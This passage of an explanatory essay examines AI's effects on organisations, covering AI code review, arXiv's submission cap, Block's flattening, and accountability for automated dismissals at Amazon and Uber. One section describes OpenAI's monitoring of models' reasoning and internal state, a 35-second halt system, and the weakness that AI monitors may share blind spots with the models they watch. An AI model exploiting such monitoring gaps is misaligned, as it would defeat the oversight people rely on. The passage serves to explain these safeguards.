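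The two accounts conflict partly because they cover different periods. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers incidents from about one week. The note could be right about the longer period even if Amazon is right about the week. Headlines saying that AI-written code had brought down the site in March still went beyond the public evidence.

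The *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule. The reported reset applied to changes in critical systems whether or not AI had helped write them, so Amazon could have required extra approvals there without having a rule about AI. It is still unclear whether Treadwell proposed a broader rule and then dropped it.

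Some engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant and frequent critic of AWS, doesn't think the outages were unusually frequent or severe for a large company. But he objects to Amazon's defense because a system lacks safeguards if one person acting on bad information can cause so much damage, wherever that information came from.

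Quinn's criticism is persuasive, and the wiki incident is a good example of a shared blind spot. The AI tool had learned from the outdated page, so an engineer who checked its advice against the same page would have found no discrepancy. Someone who knew how the system currently worked, or a trial release to a few customers, might have caught the mistake. To judge whether the 90 days of friction were worthwhile, an outsider would need the number of serious incidents per 1,000 changes before, during and after the reset, and the cost of the delay.

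### Whether machines can do the checking

When human reviewers are overloaded, one option is to have machines review the code. An AI reviewer can check the 200th change as carefully as the first, and automated tests can run thousands of cases in the time a person takes to open a file. If hurried reviewers catch 40% of faults, a machine could miss half of all faults and still do better.

There is good evidence that machines find faults people miss. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that AWS found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source programs by combining AI models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove what a program can and can't do. Many appear only when events happen in a rare order. In one standard method for getting computers to agree on a value, the events in a single round between three machines can happen in over 90,000 orders, and lost or repeated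 messages add many more. The bugs tended to be in code that handles failures, which seldom runs until something has gone wrong.

AWS is offering the technique to customers, so it has a reason to advertise the result, and the 800 bugs range from trivial to serious. But people had been reading and using these programs for years without finding or fixing those bugs. More human review could not plausibly have covered 90,000 orderings.

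The same work also shows that the kind of machine doing the checking matters. Brooker says that even the best AI models, working alone, could not diagnose and fix the subtlest of these bugs. Automated reasoning helps because it goes wrong in different ways from a language model, and an argument can't pass just because it sounds right. But it can only check a program against a statement of what the program should do. If an AI misunderstands a refund policy and writes both the program and that statement, the proof will succeed and customers will still get the wrong refund. Tests have the same weakness when whoever wrote the code also writes the tests.

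A reviewer built on the same AI model as the author may also miss the author's mistakes. The author has usually fixed the mistakes it could recognize, so most of those that remain are ones it can't. Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Reviewing code isn't a multiple-choice test, but these results are a reason not to assume that different models' errors are independent.

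In the review example, suppose the firm keeps its two hurried reviewers, who let 3.6 faults through each week, and adds an AI reviewer. If the AI reviewer catches 70% of those faults, about 1.1 escape. If it shares the author's blind spots and catches just 20%, about 2.9 escape. The same product could give either result, depending on who wrote the code, so the firm can't rely on a catch rate measured on human mistakes. It could plant known faults in AI-written changes and count how many the reviewer finds.

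False alarms also matter because most changes are sound. If the AI reviewer flags 70% of the ten faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the 190 good ones, programmers will see seven real warnings and 19 false ones a week. They may soon dismiss every warning, real or false. Warnings are much easier to take seriously when each comes with a failing example or a proof.

Machines will probably take over most routine checking, and they should wherever they catch more faults per dollar than people do. People are still useful for checking what the machines' shared assumptions leave out, such as whether a program interprets the refund policy correctly. They will do this better if they read a few important changes carefully than if they have to approve everything.

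### A cap on papers and a halt switch for AI

In late 2026, two organizations outside retail brought back ways to slow or stop their work, using very different methods. One was arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators check whether submissions are suitable, but not whether their results are correct. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that AI tools helped drive the increase. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

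On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Each person can have only three active at a time, and rejected papers count toward the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In terms of Kingman's formula, arXiv is trying to slow arrivals because it can't quickly add moderators.

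So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, around 4% more than in September. Just 21,000 people could submit that many at two papers each. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. One month is too short to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen even faster without it.

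Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' spare time, when some researchers can now get from a question to a result in days. This is a real drawback, because a limit on numbers restricts a careful scientist with three good papers as much as someone with three bad ones. But without the cap, careful work could get stuck in the queue behind careless work, or moderators could start approving papers without checking them properly. A limit that rose for people with a good track record would do less damage, although newcomers might find that unfair.

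*Control Room*, by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes a central system that tracks every job in its research infrastructure in which a model is producing output. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is one of several precautions the company announced on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and if its monitoring detects that a model has got online, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

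Control Room also stops the models if Control Room goes down. Railway brakes have worked this way since the nineteenth century. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a broken hose stops the train. This removes the temptation to keep running while the safety system is down, which is how breaking safety rules often becomes normal.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job, and a monitor has to notice a problem first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes OpenAI's monitoring. Some programs read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, and others watch its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. OpenAI says this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors this way. AI does much of this checking of other AI, so the monitors may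 share some blind spots with the models they watch.

arXiv's cap delays every prolific author, good or bad, while OpenAI's switch leaves a job alone until something looks wrong. The cap makes some sense where one bad paper does little harm and the main danger is exhausted moderators. It would be a poor defense against an AI agent that can do serious damage in its first minute online. For that, a company needs constant monitoring and a fast stop, and people who can afford to use it on a false alarm. If a researcher's deadline slips every time someone halts a job, staff will learn to hesitate, just as they did at the old plant in Fremont.

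## Removing managers and experienced staff

Managers, like checkers, are paid but don't pack boxes. If all they do is pass on information, a company whose software can do it faster loses nothing by letting them go. The payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, has acted on this idea more openly than most. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Five weeks later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board, set out the theory in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, arguing that AI could replace most of what a hierarchy does.

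### The case against hierarchy

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. They call this hierarchy an "information routing protocol". One person can manage only three to eight others, so a large army needs several levels to pass reports up and orders down. Railroads copied the structure from the military in the nineteenth century, and other companies copied the railroads.

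Reports do lose information as they pass up through layers of management. With eight people to a manager, a report in a company of 10,000 goes through about five handoffs before it reaches the chief executive. If each handoff loses a tenth of the important information, about 59% remains.

But several people in Dorsey and Botha's own history did more than pass messages. Prussia's staff officers were supposed to supply talents that incompetent generals lacked. In 1944, Robert Oppenheimer reorganized the Los Alamos laboratory around the hardest problem in building the bomb, and doing so required a decision as well as good information. Dorsey and Botha also argue that companies such as Zappos and Valve struggled with flat structures because nothing other than a hierarchy could route information well enough.

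Google's experience suggests another reason for caution about removing managers. In 2002 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, got rid of engineering managers. David Garvin of Harvard Business School later wrote that the experiment lasted only a few months, partly because too many people were going straight to Page with expense claims and personal conflicts. Software could have handled the expense claims, but sending the conflicts to Page faster would not have resolved them.

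The second premise is that work is already recorded in a form software can read. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, code, designs and discussions leave records. The premise is reasonable for programming but not for nursing. Even at Block, the records contain only what people chose to write down. They omit much local knowledge, and perhaps also doubts that employees would rather not put in writing soon after a mass layoff.

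AI is supposed to use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company that shows what people are building and what is holding them up. A second model covers customers and uses their payments, which Dorsey and Botha call "the most honest signal in the world". An "intelligence layer" then puts products together without waiting for a product manager. In their example, it predicts that a restaurant will run short of cash in a quiet season and offers a loan before the owner asks.

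Payment records show what happened but not why. Suppose sales fall equally at two restaurants, at one because it is January and at the other because the chef has left. A loan may help the first survive until spring but put the second out of business. Both owners might accept the loan, so the system would record two successes until one of them stopped repaying.

Dorsey and Botha leave ethical, novel and very high-stakes decisions to people at the "edge" of the company, where it meets the outside world. This limit is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that a situation is novel. Nobody at Block looks at the restaurant before the offer goes out, and if the software mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, nothing prompts it to refer the decision to a person.

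### What else managers do

Under the plan, Block has only three kinds of job. Individual contributors build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals", or DRIs, are responsible for a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as finding out why certain merchants are leaving, and can draw on other teams to solve it. "Player-coaches" write code or design products and help colleagues develop. The table compares these roles with the work a manager usually does.

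| A manager's work | Under Block's plan | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | World model | Some of it is not in the records |
| Setting priorities and settling conflicts | DRIs | Two DRIs may want the same engineers |
| Training and judging people | Player-coaches | They also have their own work to finish |
| Shielding staff from interruptions and pressure | No role named | DRIs can draw on any team |
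| Noticing trouble | World model and people at the edge | An exhausted colleague may still produce normal output |
| Taking responsibility | DRIs | The problem may outlast the 90 days |

Dorsey and Botha's player-coach role shows that even they don't think managers only carry information. They claim that once software carries the information, the rest of a manager's work no longer needs a permanent layer of middle managers. That depends on how much time the rest takes. A coach who spends half of a 40-hour week on eight people can give each of them two and a half hours. With 25 people, each gets 48 minutes. Replacing status meetings with software frees some time, but it doesn't shorten a conversation with someone who is struggling.

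Player-coaches also face the problem in the multitask model. Their code is much easier to count than their coaching, so they will be tempted to skip the coaching when they are busy.

Torniai criticizes the plan in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy* but calls it the most serious rethinking of corporate structure in years. Dorsey and Botha expect that parts of their plan "will likely break before they work".

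### What a good boss is worth

In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton compared how the same workers performed under different bosses at a large service company, where computers logged each worker's output and workers often changed bosses. Replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by more than adding one worker to a team of nine. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

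An earlier version of the study found that most of the bosses' effect came from teaching, because workers kept much of the improvement after they moved to another boss. A router, by contrast, contributes nothing once it stops passing messages. But the study compares good bosses with bad ones rather than with no boss, and the jobs were simple enough for a computer to count the output.

Virginia Minni's *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* studied about 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational over ten years. It identified good managers by how quickly the company had promoted them, and used the firm's rotation of managers between teams to separate each manager's effect from that of the team. Workers who got a good manager were more likely to move to a different job within the company, and their pay and productivity were still higher years later. The managers had apparently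 noticed what people were good at. An AI with enough data might learn to do some of this matching of workers to jobs, and it is one of the more promising things to try.

Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis found that employees at a large technology firm were much less likely to quit if their manager was good with people, but most other measures of performance did not consistently improve. A firm that looked only at those other measures could conclude that such managers were dispensable and discover its mistake when employees started to leave.

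Saerom Lee's *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022) used data on video-game start-ups to test directly the effect of having fewer layers of management. Flatter firms tended to make more creative games but were less successful commercially. Lee attributes the weaker commercial results to managers having too many people to direct, which lets subordinates drift into power struggles and aimless exploration. Because founders choose their own structures, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of having fewer layers from the effect of having a founder who dislikes them. The results still suggest that flattening suits a company looking for ideas better than one that moves other people's money.

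### Block's speed and errors

In May 2026, Block reported its first results since the cuts. According to the shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code by mid-April as in January. An in-house AI tool called Builderbot made 15% of all changes, with people only giving final approval. Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes.

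Some of the increase could have come from the departure of engineers who made fewer changes than their colleagues, which would raise the average without anyone working faster. But if Block cut 40% of its engineers, the same share as of its whole staff, the average would have risen by only 67% even if those engineers had been making no changes. To reach 2.5 times the old level, those who stayed would have had to make at least 50% more changes on average. Changes are a poor measure of useful work, but an increase that large probably reflects some real gain.

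More surprisingly, the share of changes that led to an incident was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. Block attributes part of the drop to a wider effort to make its systems reliable.

Most of this improvement can't be a result of removing managers. The two percentages imply that the incident rate had already halved by the end of 2025, and nearly two-thirds of the first quarter was over before Dorsey announced the cuts. The rate also depends on how engineers divide up their work. If they split the same work into 2.5 times as many changes and caused the same number of incidents, incidents per change would fall by 60%. Still, Block says that the rate kept improving in the two months after the reorganization, which contradicts any prediction of an immediate wave of failures.

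In August, Dorsey told analysts that the "biggest proof point" for the reorganization was how fast Block was shipping products, according to the call transcript (Block, 2026). His main example was Buzz, a workplace program built by a very small team. VectorShift reports in its summary of the call that Square had shipped 130 features in the first half of the year, and that code changes per engineer had risen 150% since January. A 150% rise means 2.5 times as many, so if Block counted the same way both times, engineers were making code changes no faster in August than in mid-April.

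AI helped write and review nearly all of Block's code changes in June, according to the *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Dorsey did not update the incident rate in his opening message to that letter. Block had by then spent a full quarter with the smaller staff, so an updated rate would have been more informative than another figure for speed.

### Block's profits

Block's gross profit, its revenue minus direct costs, was growing at 24% a year just before the company cut 40% of its staff. The rate was 27%, 25% and 22% in the next three quarters. So far, the cuts have not visibly hurt growth or clearly sped it up.

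Profit after running costs has risen much more. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that adjusted operating income reached $923 million in the third quarter, up from $480 million a year earlier. Block expects February's cuts to save $800–900 million a year, or $200–225 million a quarter. If it was already saving that much, the smaller payroll accounted for about half of the $443 million increase, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost all of it to lending through Cash App. The cuts had cost about $495 million by September, and savings at that rate would repay this in around seven months.

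The adjusted figure leaves out some large expenses. Under standard accounting rules, Block had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter and operating income of $447 million in the second, slightly less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it also set aside large sums for legal claims.

Losing experienced staff's judgment would also be likely to affect lending. Block's losses on transactions, loans and other consumer debts rose 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million, while the amount it lent to consumers rose 40%. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, says repayment remains strong. Losses can also grow faster than lending because a company accepts riskier borrowers and charges them enough to cover the risk. Block was already letting more people borrow before the layoffs, so the rise in losses is not evidence that the layoffs caused bad lending, though it is a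 reason to watch the next few quarters.

eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that Dorsey set a target of more than $2 million in gross profit per employee. Block should pass it this year, with a forecast of $12.63 billion and about 6,000 people, roughly twice last year's figure. Gross profit is up by only 22%, though. Most of the improvement in the ratio comes from dividing by a smaller number.

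### AI or overhiring

Dorsey's February memo said that Block was not in trouble. FOX 5 NY's *Block layoffs* (2026) quotes the memo as crediting AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". Those are two causes, and rapid hiring was at least one more. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and 13,000 by late 2023, when Dorsey told them that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Early in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the remaining staff were at risk in a reorganization already under way.

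Block shed about 7,000 jobs between late 2023 and the spring of 2026, about 3,000 of them before Dorsey announced that AI had changed how to run a company. He also acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic and had built separate structures for Square and Cash App, so merging duplicate teams, such as finance, would reduce the staff needed even without AI.

The public figures don't show how many of the last 4,000 job cuts were due to AI and how many to overhiring. Both probably mattered, since Block could hardly have kept developing software at the same pace with so few engineers and no AI tools. But a company that had not overhired would have less to cut, which is a problem for Dorsey's advice to other firms. He thinks they can repeat what Block did, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026).

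### Agents in, more people out

Block has started treating AI agents somewhat like staff. In Buzz, which it released in July, agents join a workspace as members, and the program logs each action under the agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, reports that Ahuja expects agents to start appearing on companies' organization charts. Such a log improves on a shared account because it shows which agent did what, but it doesn't establish who is accountable for the result.

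In November Block launched Builderlab, a version of these tools for other companies, and Dorsey said he saw a far larger opportunity in it than in Block itself, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). This gives Block a commercial reason to describe its reorganization as a success.

On November 4, the day after it reported higher profits, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block did not disclose how many people lost their jobs and declined to comment. The notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving people to more complex work, but did not name AI.

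Customer service and risk are close to what Dorsey and Botha call the edge, where people are supposed to sense what the model can't. Keeping people for the complex cases fits their theory, but people usually learn to handle those by starting with easy ones. Block has just cut jobs in the department with "learning" in its name, and if software handles all the easy cases, the company will need another way to train new experts.

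There is little direct evidence on morale at Block. Baller Alert reports that in February Dorsey said he was making one large cut because a series of smaller ones would be "destructive to morale", distract people from their work and reduce customers' and shareholders' trust in Block's leaders. Block says that February's restructuring ended in the second quarter, so it may regard November's cuts as separate, though employees may not.

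### Fewer layers at Amazon and Meta

Amazon and Meta have removed managers without claiming to abolish hierarchy. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained of meetings held to prepare for other meetings and told senior leaders to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% within about six months. A department that kept the same number of contributors would need about 13% fewer managers to reach a 15% increase. Amazon then cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. Jassy said the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and attributed them to culture.

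Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced something similar in March 2023, along with 10,000 job cuts. He asked many managers to become individual contributors and said that, with the company growing more slowly, it made sense to "fully utilize each manager's capacity", which is how people talk about production lines. But he also said that managing each person was very important, and that managers should generally have no more than ten people reporting to them.

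Flattening is easy to defend with a limit like that. A manager with three reports probably has time for more, and each layer a company removes saves a handoff. Flattening becomes riskier when managers have so many reports that they stop teaching them. Both companies made too many other changes in these years for their profits to show the effect of having fewer managers.

### Klarna and Ford

Other companies have found that they removed too many experienced staff, or relied too much on software to replace them. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

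In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna had decided that some customers needed a person, and began recruiting people to work remotely and on demand so that a customer could always reach one. It kept its AI assistant, which it said later in 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents. This was a much smaller reversal than a return to the old system, though critics of AI often cite it as proof that the replacement failed.

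Ford hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality tools fell short. The case fits the argument that experienced people notice things missing from the data. It is weak evidence about layoffs, though, because promoting a current employee does not reverse a job cut. The number of engineers also doesn't show how much they improved the cars; to measure that, Ford would have to compare defects in the parts they worked on with defects in similar parts they didn't.

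### How often companies rehire

Famous reversals are weak evidence of how common reversals are, because companies that cut staff and don't need them back get less press coverage. The workforce-data firm Visier looked at 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of those who were laid off later returned to the same employer. That figure covers all kinds of layoffs, so it can't show whether cuts made because of AI are more likely to go wrong.

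In a 2025 Orgvue survey of 1,163 senior business leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of these, 55%, or about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. Orgvue sells organizational planning software to companies that want help with such decisions, so it benefits if leaders worry about them.

The two figures are far apart partly because a company can regret a layoff without reversing it. It may regret a few of its cuts and stand by the rest. It may also refill a job with a contractor or a cheaper newcomer, which Visier's figure would miss because it tracks people rather than jobs. A better measure would record which jobs companies cut because of AI and whether, a year or two later, anyone was doing them, at what pay, and with how much experience.

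## Accountability when software makes the decision

A manager who dismisses someone usually has to explain why, at least to the worker and perhaps to a boss or a judge. If a company lets software decide instead, or has the manager merely confirm the software's decision, there may be nobody to give that explanation. This was the biggest worry about these tools among managers in the OECD's survey.

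### What accountability requires

Being accountable means having to explain a decision to someone who can question and judge it, with possible consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) calls this person or body a forum. The forum can be a boss, a court, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences can be as mild as bad publicity. The consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that approves of what a manager did has still held the manager to account.

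Suppose a warehouse sends a patient the wrong insulin. Responsibility is about who had a duty to get the order right, or whose mistake it was. Liability is about who must pay or be punished under the law. Traceability means someone can reconstruct what happened, for example from scanner records. Accountability means someone has to explain the mistake to people who can question the explanation and act on it.

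The warehouse can have some of these without the others. Its insurer may pay the patient without anyone explaining the error. The warehouse may also have a perfect log of who scanned each box and when, while the patient can reach only a call center whose staff can't see the log or change anything. Bovens similarly argues that transparency gives a forum useful information but does not create the forum.

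### Four ways accountability fails

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an organization's decisions that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for them. Amazon's handling of leave during the pandemic is an example. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), a New York Times investigation of a Staten Island warehouse, drew on interviews with nearly 200 current and former employees. An office in Costa Rica reviewed leave requests, another in India entered approved leave into the attendance system, and the system sent warnings to people who seemed to be absent without permission. If approved leave was entered late, an employee could get a notice that Amazon was about to fire them for abandoning their job, although nobody had decided to fire them. Amazon says it received over a million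 leave requests in a year, twice its forecast, and hired 500 people to help process them.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organization, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for their own part. The last is the fairest but takes the most investigation. Punishing every member equally is quick but would be unfair to a clerk in India with thousands of forms to type. Courts often hold the organization itself to account, so they don't have to work out who did what.

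In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully do that if the machine keeps changing its own rules, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. The Chinese delivery software may be an example, because it could learn from riders who ran red lights even though no engineer had written a rule telling them to. But the company could have foreseen that hurried riders would break the law, and its managers could see the deadlines getting shorter year after year. Even if a company can't predict what its software will learn, it can check the results, and it is responsible if it doesn't.

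Dan Davies, an economist and former investment analyst, introduced the term accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which no reachable person can answer for or change a decision. Dan Cavagnaro, who worked at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, encountered one in 2020. He was trying to return from leave, but Amazon's attendance system recorded him as a no-show, and he could not reach anyone by phone or email to correct it. His last email, which said in capitals that he wished to remain employed, went unanswered, and Amazon fired him. Amazon answered for the decision only after Kantor and other newspaper reporters asked about it. The company offered him his job back, and a spokesperson said his case "should have been handled better".

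The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but the person blamed protects the system and its makers. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

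Investigators found that Vasquez had been watching a video on a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when it almost always works, and Uber had designed a job that required it.

### A driver dismissed by a score

Suppose an honest delivery driver is fired by message. A software vendor built a score that estimates whether a driver is stealing parcels. A large delivery contractor bought it and decided to dismiss everyone it flagged, and one of the contractor's managers approved this dismissal in 15 seconds.

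The contractor may dismiss honest drivers even if everyone involved told the truth. The vendor found that its score correctly classified 99% of thieves and 99% of honest drivers. If 100 of the contractor's 10,000 drivers are thieves, the score flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest drivers, which is another 99. If the contractor dismisses everyone the score flags, half of the people it dismisses are honest.

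| Who | What they could have done differently | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Warned that half of the flags could be wrong | It may not have known how many thieves there were, or how the contractor would use the score |
| Contractor | Treated a flag as a reason to investigate | Investigating takes staff time |
| Manager | Refused to approve this dismissal | 15 seconds, no evidence except the score and perhaps no authority to refuse |

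The manager's name is on the approval, so they are most likely to be the moral crumple zone. But a person can only really decide if they have evidence beyond the score, time to consider it and the authority to refuse. The contractor controlled all three. It also chose to treat a reason for suspicion as grounds for dismissal, so it should answer for most of what happened. If the vendor advertised 99% accuracy without explaining what that meant, it should answer for some of it too.

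The contractor can't easily argue that a proper review was too expensive. Approving all 198 dismissals at 15 seconds each takes about 50 minutes. Spending 20 minutes on each, enough to look at the evidence and call the driver, takes 66 hours. At $30 an hour, the extra time costs about $1,950, or $20 for each honest driver who might keep their job.

An outsider could also check whether the manager reviews dismissals before approving them. If half of the flags are wrong and the manager has approved all 198 dismissals, the manager is not reviewing them.

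### Amazon's automatic notices

Documents from a 2018 labor case described an Amazon system that generated warnings and terminations over productivity or quality "without input from supervisors", according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. In about 13 months, Amazon had fired some 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of the workforce. When The Verge published the documents in 2019, Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired people, because managers could intervene.

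When software issues dismissal notices that managers can withdraw, a worker loses their job unless a manager steps in, whereas under the older arrangement a worker kept it unless a manager acted. Kantor and colleagues report that at Staten Island, the system counted time off task as the worker's fault unless a manager entered an acceptable excuse, such as a broken machine. One manager might be keeping track of 100 people, which leaves at most six minutes per person in a ten-hour shift.

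Amazon told the reporters that less than 1% of terminations in 2019 were over speed or time off task. That is hard to reconcile with the Baltimore figure. Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150% a year, so even if "terminations" included everyone who left, 1% would be about 1.5 dismissals for every 100 jobs, compared with about ten in Baltimore. Baltimore may have been an unusual warehouse, or Amazon may have become more lenient by 2019.

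Dayana Santos, another Staten Island worker, liked the metrics and sometimes raced her colleagues for fun. One day her bus was late and Amazon moved her to a different job. Someone else was using her station there, so she walked around the warehouse looking for a free one while her time off task added up. Amazon fired her that afternoon and later contested her unemployment benefits. A judge sided with Santos because she had never received a warning and Amazon hadn't proved that she was off task. Amazon tracked its workers' shifts minute by minute, but at the hearing it had to justify what it had concluded from those records.

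Drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels in their own cars as independent contractors, have fewer ways to get a hearing. In 2021 Bloomberg interviewed 15 of them, including four who said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran in Phoenix, said the software had penalized him for problems he couldn't control, such as locked apartment complexes. He appealed by email and lost. Drivers had to pay $200 to take a dispute to arbitration. Amazon said that it investigates every appeal and that the drivers' accounts did not represent most people's experience. Fifteen interviews can't show how often Amazon wrongly dismisses Flex drivers, but a short phone call would reveal a problem like a locked gate.

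### Real and symbolic review at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that Uber's software had flagged the drivers and that, according to Uber, two members of its risk team then made the decision. Uber's protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings. European data-protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so the outcome depended on whether the two employees had actually made the decision.

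For three of the drivers, Uber couldn't explain how its employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. A lower court had accepted the same reviews as genuine. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

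The court's approach would also settle the case of the honest delivery driver. A 15-second approval adds nothing to the score, but a 20-minute review with a phone call might. An interview can still lead to an unfair decision if the interviewer has already made up their mind, but it gives the driver a chance to say something that isn't in the data.

Both companies argued that explaining how they detect fraud would reveal trade secrets and help people evade detection. This worry is reasonable, because a driver who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. But the court thought that refusing to explain was disproportionate, given the harm that unexplained dismissals do to drivers. A company can usually tell a driver which trips looked suspicious without revealing the formula.

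In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day of delay, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, which the French regulator, CNIL, passed on. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud and when it suspended or removed those with low ratings. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA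 fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it excludes other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The appeal will have to settle whether people really made the permanent decisions, much as the Amsterdam court had to in 2023.

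The regulator dealt with the problem of many hands by fining the company, so it didn't need to identify a guilty employee. But the fine doesn't replace the income drivers lost, and it came eight years after the first incidents. Sterling reports that a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action for compensation. Another collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber unlawfully uses drivers' data to set their pay and allocate rides without telling them enough about how.

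### Subcontracted delivery

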